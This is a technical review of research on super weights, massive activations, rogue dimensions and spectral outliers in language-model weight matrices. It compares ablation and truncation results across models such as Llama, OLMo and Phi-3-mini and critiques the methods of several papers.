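One can test whether a model needs a particular weight by setting it to zero and running the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, makes the model produce gibberish. They called such weights super weights and listed examples in nine models. All the listed weights are in down-projections, most of them in the first few layers.

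A super weight need not be the largest weight in its model. Llama-7B contains larger weights whose removal does little harm, so a histogram of the weights would not have identified its super weight.

### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

Yu and colleagues ran each model once on a single prompt and recorded the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection. In Llama-7B both jumped in layer 2 (counting from 0). The largest input came from neuron 7003 and the largest output was at residual coordinate 3968. If the neuron's value x₇₀₀₃ and its weight to that coordinate are both far above normal, their product makes up nearly all of the output:

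y₃₉₆₈ ≈ W₃₉₆₈,₇₀₀₃ x₇₀₀₃.

The two indices locate the weight. Yu and colleagues then set it to zero and repeated the search until no very large activations remained.

This procedure finds large products of a weight and a neuron's value, so the weights it finds aren't necessarily the largest. A weight of 0.5 on a neuron with the value 400 adds 200 to the residual stream, while a weight of 2 on a neuron with the value 0.01 adds 0.02. The procedure would also miss any important weight that doesn't cause a large activation.

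The jump in the output is a massive activation, a value thousands of times larger than typical that appears at a fixed coordinate on a few tokens. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation when they can trace it to a super weight. In Llama-7B it stays nearly constant from layer 2 onwards, because later layers only add to the residual stream. Removing the super weight reduced the activation by 75%, so other weights supply the remaining quarter.

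### What removing one weight does to Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues measured perplexity on two collections of text and accuracy on seven tasks. A perplexity of 5.67 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 5.67 tokens.

| Change to Llama-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
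| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

Guessing would give a mean accuracy of about 29%, so the damaged model does only slightly better than chance. The worst result was on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy there fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

Without the super weight, the model mostly predicts common function words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight had "the" as its top prediction, at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the average probability of "the" about doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

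The last row of the table shows the results of a test of whether the super weight matters only because of the activation it creates. Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation in the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity remained above 700 on WikiText-2. The weight also multiplies neuron 7003's value on every other token, and restoring one activation doesn't restore those contributions.

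Even the 42% may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores, on HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the original model's to two decimal places. That would be surprising in a model with such high perplexity, and it could be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery was about 31%.

### Super weights line up in rows and columns

The directory that Yu and colleagues published gives each super weight's row and column:

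| Model | Residual coordinate (row) | Neuron (column) and its layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3968 | 7003 (layer 2) |
| Llama-13B | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 (layer 2) |
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 12817 and 17439 (layer 3), 14386 (layer 10) |
| Llama-2-7B | 2533 | 7890 (layer 1) |
| Llama-2-13B | 4743 | 7678 (layer 3) |
| Mistral-7B | 2070 | 7310 (layer 1) |
| OLMo-1B | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 (layer 1) |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 7467 (layer 1), 8275 (layer 2), 453 (layer 7), 2300 (layer 24) |
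| Phi-3-mini | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 (layer 2), 2723 (layer 4) |

In every model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights feed a single residual coordinate. OLMo-7B's four super weights are in different layers, but all feed coordinate 269. If their rows were random, the chance of all four sharing a coordinate would be about one in 69 billion. Phi-3-mini's six super weights connect each of two neurons to each of three coordinates.

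Super weights also stay in the same positions after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat as in the corresponding base models.

Super weights with the same row index have a combined effect on singular values only if they are in the same matrix. OLMo-7B's four super weights add to the same coordinate of the residual stream, but each is in a different down-projection, so they cannot combine in a single row. The two in OLMo-1B can, because both are in layer 1, as can the pairs in Llama-13B's layer 2 and Llama-30B's layer 3.

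In Phi-3-mini, each of the two matrices has three super weights in one column. A single weight must exceed about 71σ to produce a spectral spike in a matrix of that shape (3,072 × 8,192), while three equal weights in one column must each exceed only about 41σ.

### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on ten models. They used coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues for five models, and removed the two largest weights in the down-projections for the other five.

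| Model | Weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 at listed coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 at listed coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 at listed coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 at listed coordinates | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 at listed coordinates | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
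| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy on these questions despite an enormous perplexity. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a badly damaged model can still pick the likeliest of four fixed answers because this is easier than generating text.

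The replication strongly supports the original finding. However, the origin of the Llama-3-8B coordinates is unclear, because the model appears neither in the paper's directory nor in the copy published on the site of Apple, where the research took place. Removing three weights still made the model's perplexity infinite, so those weights clearly matter.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the five null results that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the models that did not collapse are exactly the ones in which they chose weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already found that removing 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B barely affects it, so one would expect a null result from removing two large weights even in a model that has super weights.

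The five null results show that size is a poor way to find super weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weight is 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing it has no measurable effect. These five models may still have super weights. Searching for activation spikes would be a much better test, and it takes only one forward pass per model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably has at least one super weight, since it has the same architecture as Llama-3-8B.

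The replication also checked whether the search depends on the prompt. Across 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes every time, and another four did so in at least half of the passages. The spikes therefore depend more on the model's weights than on the text, and a single prompt is enough to find the main ones. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a consistent spike does not by itself mean a weight is critical.

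#### Training only the large weights

Subramanian and colleagues also trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy with all but its largest weights frozen, varying the number trained from 100 to 8,192. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25% however many they trained. Also training each weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix didn't help, but training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections raised accuracy to 64.2%.

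They also tried LoRA, which leaves the original matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. Rank-8 LoRA on the down-projections reached 68.8%. A LoRA update changes all the weights of a matrix together, whereas sparse training changes a few entries and leaves the rest of their rows and columns unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues think this difference is why training only the large weights fails. The random-weight result rules out the simpler explanation that training so few weights can never work.

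The random-weight control used only one random seed. At most two of the 8,192 large weights are in the published directory, so the experiment mostly tests large weights in general.

### The super neuron in Llama-2-7B

Yu and colleagues located Llama-2-7B's super weight at row 2533 and column 7890 in layer 1. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of the vectors that feed each neuron in that layer. A few neurons had exceptionally long vectors, including neuron 7890, which matches the super weight's column. They call these neurons super neurons.

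In Llama-2-7B, the value of a neuron is

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the normalised residual vector, g and u are the neuron's rows in the gate-projection and up-projection, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The value is large only if x points along g and also has a large product with u. For neuron 7890, the first token in the text meets both conditions, and later tokens do not.

The neuron's weights in the down-projection have a heavy-tailed distribution, with most close to zero and a few very large. One of the large weights leads to coordinate 2533. The pattern falls between the single entry and the column described earlier, because it occupies one column but has most of its squared length in a few rows.

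At the input to layer 2's attention, after normalisation, the first token has a value of 1.26 at coordinate 2533, about 263 times the mean absolute value over its coordinates (0.0048).

Li and colleagues attribute the first token's special role to attention. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens, which reduces variance. The first token has no earlier tokens to average with, so its variance isn't reduced. To test this explanation, they stopped the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens. It then became an attention sink, meaning that it received a disproportionate share of attention, as the first token normally does.

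Increasing the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but scaling the output up did not. These experiments support the link between variance and attention sinks. The evidence that neuron 7890 links the two comes from its weights and its response to the first token.

A super neuron may be easier to detect in the gate-projection's spectrum than in the down-projection's. In the gate-projection, the neuron is a whole row, and in a matrix with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, a row produces a spike once its length is about 1.62 times that of the others. In the down-projection, a single weight must exceed 82σ to produce one. Li and colleagues plot the row lengths but don't compare them with a noise threshold.

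### Rogue dimensions in BERT and GPT-2

Researchers found critical coordinates in language models several years before they found super weights. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and several related models. Each layer of these models ends with a normalisation step that has a learned gain and bias for every coordinate. In at least half of BERT-base's layers, the gain and the bias at coordinates 308 and 381 were both at least three standard deviations from their means.

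Setting the gains and biases of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 numbers, but it raised BERT-base's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. The same change to two random coordinates raised the loss to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

Training could repair most of the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the two coordinates in a BERT model already trained for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, but disabling them before that training lowered it by only 1.4 points.

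These gains and biases are vectors separate from the weight matrices, so a spectral analysis of the matrices would not include them. The matrices of the linear layers often had unusually large rows at the same coordinates, but setting those rows to zero caused no significant change. In GPT-2, which has no normalisation at the end of each layer, Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in the down-projections.

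*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) introduced the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates whose values dominate comparisons between residual vectors. These comparisons usually use cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. One coordinate with very large values can make up most of that sum. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean value of 180, while the values at the others had a standard deviation of 0.77.

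Removing that coordinate almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. The new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, the similarities computed after removing three coordinates explained 23% of the variance in the original ones.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set single coordinates to zero in each of the last four layers, one layer at a time, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the predictions. This seems to contradict Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled a coordinate in every layer at once, but both results could hold if a coordinate matters a great deal early in a network and very little near the end.

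### How weights write to and read from massive coordinates

A massive activation can occur at a coordinate without a large weight row there, because the activation is a sum of weights times neuron values, accumulated over layers. One weight on a very active neuron can make the sum large, as can many ordinary contributions with the same sign. Even a row of large weights may add little if its neurons are inactive or their contributions cancel.

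In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) measured both activations and weights in four models they trained, which used the Llama and Qwen3 architectures and had 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. They trained each model on only 5 billion tokens of text, far fewer than are used for released models, so the results may not carry over exactly to released models.

A coordinate counted as massive if its magnitude ever exceeded five times the median in the same residual vector. This loose criterion selected only 5 to 10 coordinates per model, and the largest values ranged from 280 to 3,920.

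For each coordinate, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues computed the score

1 / (1 + r),

where r is the squared length of the coordinate's column (in a matrix that reads from the stream) or row (in one that writes to it), divided by the average for that matrix. A score of 0.5 means an average length, and a score of 1 means that the column or row is zero. They took the highest score across layers, so each figure describes the layer where the column or row is relatively shortest. The medians for the ten massive coordinates of the 1.28-billion-parameter model are below, together with the values of r that they imply.

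| Matrix | Relation to the residual stream | Score | Squared length relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values | reads | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Attention queries | reads | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Attention keys | reads | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Gate- and up-projections | reads | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Attention output | writes | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Down-projection | writes | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Matrices that read from the residual stream, unlike those that write to it, partly ignore the massive coordinates. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness. In all four models, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate for the attention value, gate and up projections. This may explain why massive activations persist, since a layer that barely responds to a coordinate has little information with which to correct an extreme value there.

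The attention keys are a partial exception. A key is the vector that determines how much attention a token receives. Li and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-2-7B comes almost entirely from coordinate 2533, so a key matrix with zero weights on that coordinate could not produce the attention sink.

#### How a layer writes to a coordinate that it barely reads

An MLP layer can write a large value to coordinate k without reading coordinate k, because its neurons can respond to a direction made up of other coordinates. The value of a gated neuron is roughly a product of two linear functions of the input, so the layer's output at coordinate k is approximately a quadratic function. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, following earlier work, write its dominant part as

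λ (s · h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a unit vector and λ is the gain. For massive coordinates, λ was much higher than for other coordinates, and the dominant part made up more of the whole function. The vectors s for different massive coordinates were only slightly more similar to each other than those for ordinary coordinates.

Among the massive coordinates, those with stronger amplification had down-projection rows with a higher inverse participation ratio, meaning the rows were concentrated on fewer neurons. This fits the account of super weights, in which a coordinate receives its extreme value through one or a few connections and the rest of the row can be ordinary.

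Such a connection is hard to detect from the row's length. In a row of 8,192 weights with standard deviation σ, adding a single weight of 18σ increases the squared length by only 4%, which is about the excess in the table, though the same weight would be an extreme outlier on a histogram.

#### Forcing the network to read massive coordinates

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained two versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model with the attention value matrix kept orthogonal, so that all its columns had the same length and it could not respond more weakly to some coordinates than to others. Massive activations still appeared, with maximum values of 2,080 and 2,120, compared with 2,270 in the original model. The query matrix and the gate- and up-projections still responded weakly to the massive coordinates.

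In another version, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fixed the gate- and up-projections as random orthogonal matrices. The maximum fell to 681, but the number of massive coordinates rose from 10 to 11. Fixing these matrices also left the model with fewer trainable weights, which may partly explain the lower maximum. The results make it unlikely that one matrix alone sustains massive activations, but the researchers trained each version with a single random seed, so the exact differences in size are less informative.

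Weak reading, which appears as a short column, can affect the smallest singular values. Stacking this model's gate- and up-projections gives a matrix with 16,384 rows and 2,048 columns. If the rest of the matrix were noise, a column would produce an unusually small singular value once its squared length fell below about 0.65 of the average. The measured median is 0.59 of the average. A search restricted to large singular values would miss such a column.

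### Comparing the measured sizes with the detection threshold

Yu and colleagues' directory lists the coordinates of super weights but not their values. Subramanian and colleagues report some values but not the noise level σ. The published figures alone therefore support only conditional conclusions, but the models are public, so anyone can look up both quantities.

The largest weight Subramanian and colleagues report for OLMo-1B is 0.83. It is probably in a down-projection, because they compare it with the down-projection weights they removed from other models. OLMo-1B's down-projections have 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, so the threshold is exactly 64σ, and this weight alone produces a spike only if σ is below about 0.013. If both of the model's super weights in row 1764 were this size, their combined strength would be 1.17, and σ would only need to be below 0.018.

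Another pair of figures allows a rough estimate of σ. Subramanian and colleagues report that OLMo-1B's super weights have a mean magnitude of 0.206 and are 58.4 times as large as their neighbours. If the ratio compares two averages, a typical neighbour has a magnitude of about 0.0035, which implies a σ of 0.0044 if the weights are Gaussian. The weight of 0.83 would then be about 188σ and would produce a spike at 215σ, well above the bulk edge at 136σ. A weight of 0.206 would be 47σ, which is too small to produce a spike by itself.

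This estimate is uncertain, though, because the figure of 58.4 may instead be an average of separate ratios, which a few tiny neighbours could have inflated. If σ were 0.02, the weight of 0.83 would be only about 42σ and would stay hidden.

The models of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues allow a more direct comparison for whole rows. In a down-projection with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, a row produces a spike when its squared length exceeds 1.5 times that of the others. The median ratio was 1.04 for the massive coordinates and 1.17 for the four most extreme. Both medians use the layer where each row is relatively shortest, so they don't rule out a spike in another layer. They show that a coordinate can have massive activations without a large row in every down-projection.

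Large weights can be concentrated in certain rows. Subramanian and colleagues found that the 10,000 largest weights of OLMo-7B fall on only 573 different row numbers, whereas random positions would cover about 3,700 of the model's 4,096 residual coordinates. In OLMo-1B, the 10,000 largest weights cover 1,889 of 2,048, close to the 2,030 expected by chance. These comparisons assume that the counts combine rows with the same number across layers and that every row is a residual coordinate, although some of the largest weights are in matrices whose rows represent something else.

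Passing the threshold would not make a weight important to the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weight, 1.20, is in a down-projection with 1,536 rows and 8,960 columns, so it produces a spike if σ is below about 0.020. Removing it had no measurable effect on the model's predictions. Llama-7B cannot generate text without its super weight, which would produce no spike on its own if it were smaller than 82σ.

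## Outlying singular values measured in released language models

Many weight matrices in released language models have singular values above the bulk edge. Two recent surveys report very different numbers of them, largely because they estimate the edge differently. Neither survey checked whether the corresponding singular vectors are localised, so their results don't show whether an outlying singular value comes from a few large weights or from a pattern spread over thousands.

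### Which matrices have spikes

Staats and colleagues examined BERT-base, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410M, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They calculated σ for each matrix from the standard deviation of its weights. On average across all layers, the query matrices departed further from the noise curve than the attention-output matrices in all three models. The results for layer 10 of the two newer models follow.

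| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | spikes | spikes |
| Key and value | spikes | spikes, and outliers below the bulk |
| Attention output | within the bulk | within the bulk |
| Gate-projection | (not in this model) | outliers, including some below the bulk |
| Up-projection | outliers above and below the bulk | outliers, including some below the bulk |
| Down-projection | outliers above and below the bulk | no outliers below the bulk |

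Only a matrix that isn't square can have outliers below the bulk. Llama-3.1-8B's key and value matrices, for example, have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so if their entries were noise, their singular values would lie between 32σ and 96σ.

To find out whether the outliers have anything to do with the text a model processes, Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors of each matrix with the main directions in its inputs. They computed the covariance matrix of the inputs and its eigenvectors f_j, and then took, for each singular vector v_k, the largest overlap

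O_k = max_j (v_k · f_j).

For a random direction in BERT-base's 768 dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.12. In the up-projection of BERT-base's layer 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, so a single input direction accounts for more than a quarter of the singular vector's squared length. The overlap was much lower inside the bulk. The query matrix of Llama-3.1-8B had the same pattern at the top of its spectrum. Pythia's attention-output matrix, which has no outliers in that layer, had no notable overlap.

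A singular vector can have a high overlap with an input direction whether or not it is localised, because the input direction may itself be spread over many coordinates or lie almost entirely along one. Massive activations make the second case quite possible. The inverse participation ratio of v_k would have distinguished the two cases. The comparison did not include the left singular vectors, which describe the directions of a matrix's output.

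The pattern changes during training and varies with depth. After the first 1,000 training steps, the top singular vectors of every matrix type in Pythia's layer 10 overlapped with input directions. The attention-output matrix later lost this overlap, while the singular vectors with the smallest singular values in the down-projection developed it only late in training. In layer 15, the attention-output matrix still had some overlap at the end of training. The down-projections that Staats and colleagues plot individually come from layers 5, 10 and 15, but most known super weights are in the first few layers, so the survey provides little evidence about the matrices that contain them.

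### Removing parts of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues then tested how removing different singular values affects Pythia's perplexity. They sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily from the group of largest singular values to the group of smallest. In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values had much effect.

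In the up- and down-projections, by contrast, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing some of the middle groups, even though the middle groups contain larger values. These matrices also have outliers below the bulk. A compression method that always discards the smallest singular values would therefore discard some useful ones.

The effect of removing small singular values also depends on whether it is done before or after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT and then fine-tuned it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, its accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds, but it fell sharply when they fine-tuned first and removed the same tenth afterwards. They use this to reconcile two earlier papers that disagreed about whether small singular values matter, since only one fine-tuned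 its models before compressing them.

Another of their experiments shows that damage from removing singular values is not by itself evidence that a matrix contains learned structure. They trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to random guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes. Its later layers had learned to depend on the particular random values in the first two.

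### Counting outliers in attention matrices

Dewage and colleagues counted spectral outliers in the attention matrices of 11 models, from BERT-base to Llama-3-8B. They estimated σ from the median singular value, which a few strong spikes would barely affect. Writing γ for the larger dimension of the matrix divided by the smaller, their formula is

σ² × (smaller dimension) = median(s_k²) / (1 + γ).

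In the formula, 1 + γ corresponds to the midpoint of the range of s_k² in noise, which is higher than the median. For an n × n noise matrix, the midpoint is 2nσ² and the median is about 0.65nσ². The formula therefore gives a third of the true variance and puts the edge at 57% of its correct position. Dewage and colleagues mention that the formula is approximate and that the exact median differs "slightly", which greatly understates the difference for square matrices.

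The table compares some of their per-layer averages with the values the same formula would give for pure noise. The noise values follow from the Marchenko–Pastur density, assuming the standard expression for the edge. Each share is the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that comes from singular values above the estimated edge.

| Matrix | Size | Outliers reported | Outliers in noise | Share reported | Share in noise |
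|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 138 | 75% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 138 | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 16% | 15% |

Most of the outliers reported in the square matrices would thus also appear in matrices of pure noise. This probably also explains why Dewage and colleagues count 1,490 outliers per layer in the attention-output matrices of Llama-3-8B, while Staats and colleagues found that the singular values of the same matrices in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B lie within the bulk. The outlier counts for the query and key matrices clearly exceed those for noise, so the two surveys agree that these matrices contain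 learned structure. The value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B are almost indistinguishable from noise by this measure.

The correction undermines one of the paper's main findings. In Llama-3-8B, several query heads share each key and value head, which shrinks the value matrix to a quarter of its height in Llama-2-7B. Dewage and colleagues report that sharing heads sharply reduces the structure in value matrices, citing a drop in the count from 1,392 in Llama-2-7B to 219 in Llama-3-8B. But the count for pure noise falls by a larger proportion, from 1,290 to 138, because the matrix has a different shape.

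#### What the deletions show

Deleting all 112,458 outlying singular values from Mistral-7B's attention matrices lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, from 81.4% to 25.6%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.7% to 26.9%. Both scores are close to what guessing would give. The outliers are clearly important as a group, but they make up about a third of all the singular values in those matrices and most of the squared weight in the query, key and output matrices.

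For comparison, Dewage and colleagues deleted 139,423 randomly chosen singular values below the threshold from Llama-1-7B. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag and 6 points on MMLU. However, the deleted values were smaller than those above the threshold, and the two deletions were done on different models without matching the amount of squared weight removed.

The threshold fails for the value matrices of Llama-3-8B. Deleting 7,013 singular values below it, about 219 per layer, lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%. Most of the model's measured knowledge therefore depended on singular values that the method classifies as noise-like.

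Dewage and colleagues also removed large individual weights from Llama-3-8B, setting every weight beyond four standard deviations to zero in one type of matrix at a time. The query matrices had 883,337 such weights, about 26 times as many as a Gaussian distribution would give, and removing them lowered MMLU accuracy to 48.8%. Removing 234,239 from the key matrices lowered it to 44.2%, and removing 98,866 from the value matrices lowered it to 61.2%. Without a control that removes equally many ordinary weights, it's hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the size of the removed weights.

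#### Coordinate 2533 again

Dewage and colleagues looked for coordinates of the residual stream whose rows or columns in the weight matrices are unusually long, meaning more than four standard deviations above the average length. In Llama-2-7B, one of the most persistent was coordinate 2533, which the super weight writes to. Its column was unusually long in the query matrices of all 32 layers and in the key matrices of 12, and its row was unusually long in the attention-output matrices of 13.

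In a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix, a column passes this test if it is 4.4% longer than average, but it must be about 41% longer than average to produce a spike. The columns at coordinate 2533 may well exceed the 41% threshold, but the paper doesn't connect them to the spectrum. One could do so by checking whether any top right singular vector of the query matrix has a large component on coordinate 2533.

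### Llama-2-7B's super weight under truncation

Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, came close to testing whether a super weight forms a spectral spike. They took the down-projection in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, which contains the super weight at row 2533 and column 7890, and kept only its r largest singular values. They then increased r until the super weight returned, which took a rank of at least 1,500 out of a maximum of 4,096.

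To see what this says about the spectrum, write out a single entry of the truncated matrix. With u_ik and v_jk for component i of u_k and component j of v_k, it is

Ŵ_ij = s₁u_i1v_j1 + s₂u_i2v_j2 + … + s_r u_ir v_jr.

Each singular value contributes its size multiplied by two vector components. If the weight forms its own spike at the top of the spectrum, u₁ has most of its length on row i and v₁ has most of its length on column j, so the k = 1 term already returns most of the weight. For a weight of size θ in noise, the formulas given earlier for s₁ and for the two components combine into a simple expression:

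s₁u_i1v_j1 = θ × (1 − mnσ⁴/θ⁴).

The expression is zero at the detection threshold, which is about 82σ for this matrix, and approaches θ quickly above it.

| Size of the weight | Part returned at rank one |
|---|---|
| 90σ | 31% |
| 100σ | 55% |
| 150σ | 91% |
| 200σ | 97% |
| 300σ | 99.4% |

The same reasoning applies to a row or column that forms a strong spike. If column j forms one, v₁ is nearly e_j and s₁u₁ is nearly the column, so the first term reproduces all the weights in the column, including any super weight. A super weight that doesn't return until rank 1,500 is therefore unlikely to belong to a strong spike of any of these kinds.

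Zagitov and colleagues instead argue that truncation discards super weights because it minimises the total squared error, and a single weight makes up a negligible part of the total squared weight. That can't be the whole reason, because in a matrix of this shape a weight of 200σ accounts for less than 0.1% of the total, yet a rank-one truncation keeps 97% of its value. Whether a weight survives truncation depends on how large it is compared with the largest singular value of the rest of the matrix, and on whether other weights reinforce it.

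#### How much weight the result can bear

The paper doesn't specify how close to its original value a weight must be to count as restored, and the interpretation of the result depends on that tolerance. If the tolerance were 10%, the result would be strong evidence against a spike. If it were 1%, even a weight of 200σ with its own spike would not count as restored at rank one, because 2.8% of its value would still be missing. The missing part has to come from the many small terms of the bulk, so restoring such a weight could also require a high rank.

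The average fraction of a weight restored at rank r, with each weight counted in proportion to its square, equals the fraction of the total squared singular values that truncation keeps. This is because multiplying each entry of W by the same entry of Ŵ and adding up the products gives s₁² + … + s_r². For noise of this shape, rank 1,500 keeps about 62%. A super weight fully restored at that rank would have been restored somewhat faster than the average weight, but much more slowly than one with its own spike.

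Zagitov and colleagues ran a control on the down-projection of layer 17, which has no known super weight. The largest weights there were recovered fairly smoothly as the rank increased. Weights chosen by a score that combines their size with the activity of their neurons stayed well short of full recovery until the rank approached its maximum. The researchers had found much the same in layer 1, where recovering all the weights selected by a sparse-plus-low-rank method required nearly the full rank.

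A high-rank barrier is therefore not unique to super weights. Many weights in a matrix with a broad spectrum depend on thousands of small terms, and the super weight returned earlier than these other sets. The control is hard to interpret because the paper gives two formulas for the score, which would select quite different weights. One formula divides the weight's size by the size of its neuron's activity, and the other multiplies the two.

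The experiment covers one super weight in one model, so it suggests but does not establish that Llama-2-7B's super weight is undetectable from the singular values of its matrix. Because the model is public, anyone could settle this by computing s_k u_ik v_jk for the weight's row i and column j and checking whether any of the first few terms is large.

### The leading direction of a whole layer

At first sight, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They predicted the direction of massive activations in Llama-2-7B from a leading singular vector, in the very layer that contains the super weight. (They count the embedding as layer 0 and so call it layer 2.)

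They collected all residual vectors longer than 500 while the model processed 1,000 passages from WikiText-2. Whatever the text, the layer or the position, these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between any two of them. Next they approximated each layer by a single matrix,

L = (I + F)(I + A).

Here A is the product of the normalisation gains, the value matrix and the attention-output matrix, which is the linear map that attention applies to a token that can attend only to itself. F stands for the MLP layer and is the product of the normalisation gains, a linear map fitted to the gated neurons, and the down-projection. The identity matrices I carry the residual stream through unchanged.

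The leading left singular vector of L was 6.05 degrees from the observed direction in the layer where the long vectors appear, and 2.93 degrees in the late layer where they disappear. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually more than 89 degrees apart. At an angle of 6.05 degrees, about 99% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Wang and colleagues also found that a component along the leading right singular vector of F triggers the growth. When they fed each right singular vector into the real MLP layer at unit length, only the leading one produced a very large output. A token at the start of a text has a component of about 1.5 along this vector, and the same token in second place usually has a much smaller one. The MLP raises the average length of first-token vectors from 3.49 to 932. Removing the component along the leading vector just before the MLP stopped the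 long vectors from appearing and made the model generate random text.

#### How the amplification works

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the growth to individual weights in the same MLP layer. Write h for the normalised input and g_i and u_i for neuron i's gate and up rows. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and Sun and colleagues observed that it does so for the tokens with massive activations. The output at coordinate k is then approximately

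y_k ≈ Σ_i W_ki (g_i · h)(u_i · h) = hᵀS_k h,

where S_k is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. For the massive coordinates, S_k has one eigenvalue λ_k far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector s is nearly the same for all of these coordinates. The output is therefore close to λ_k(s · h)², the form that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used for their own models.

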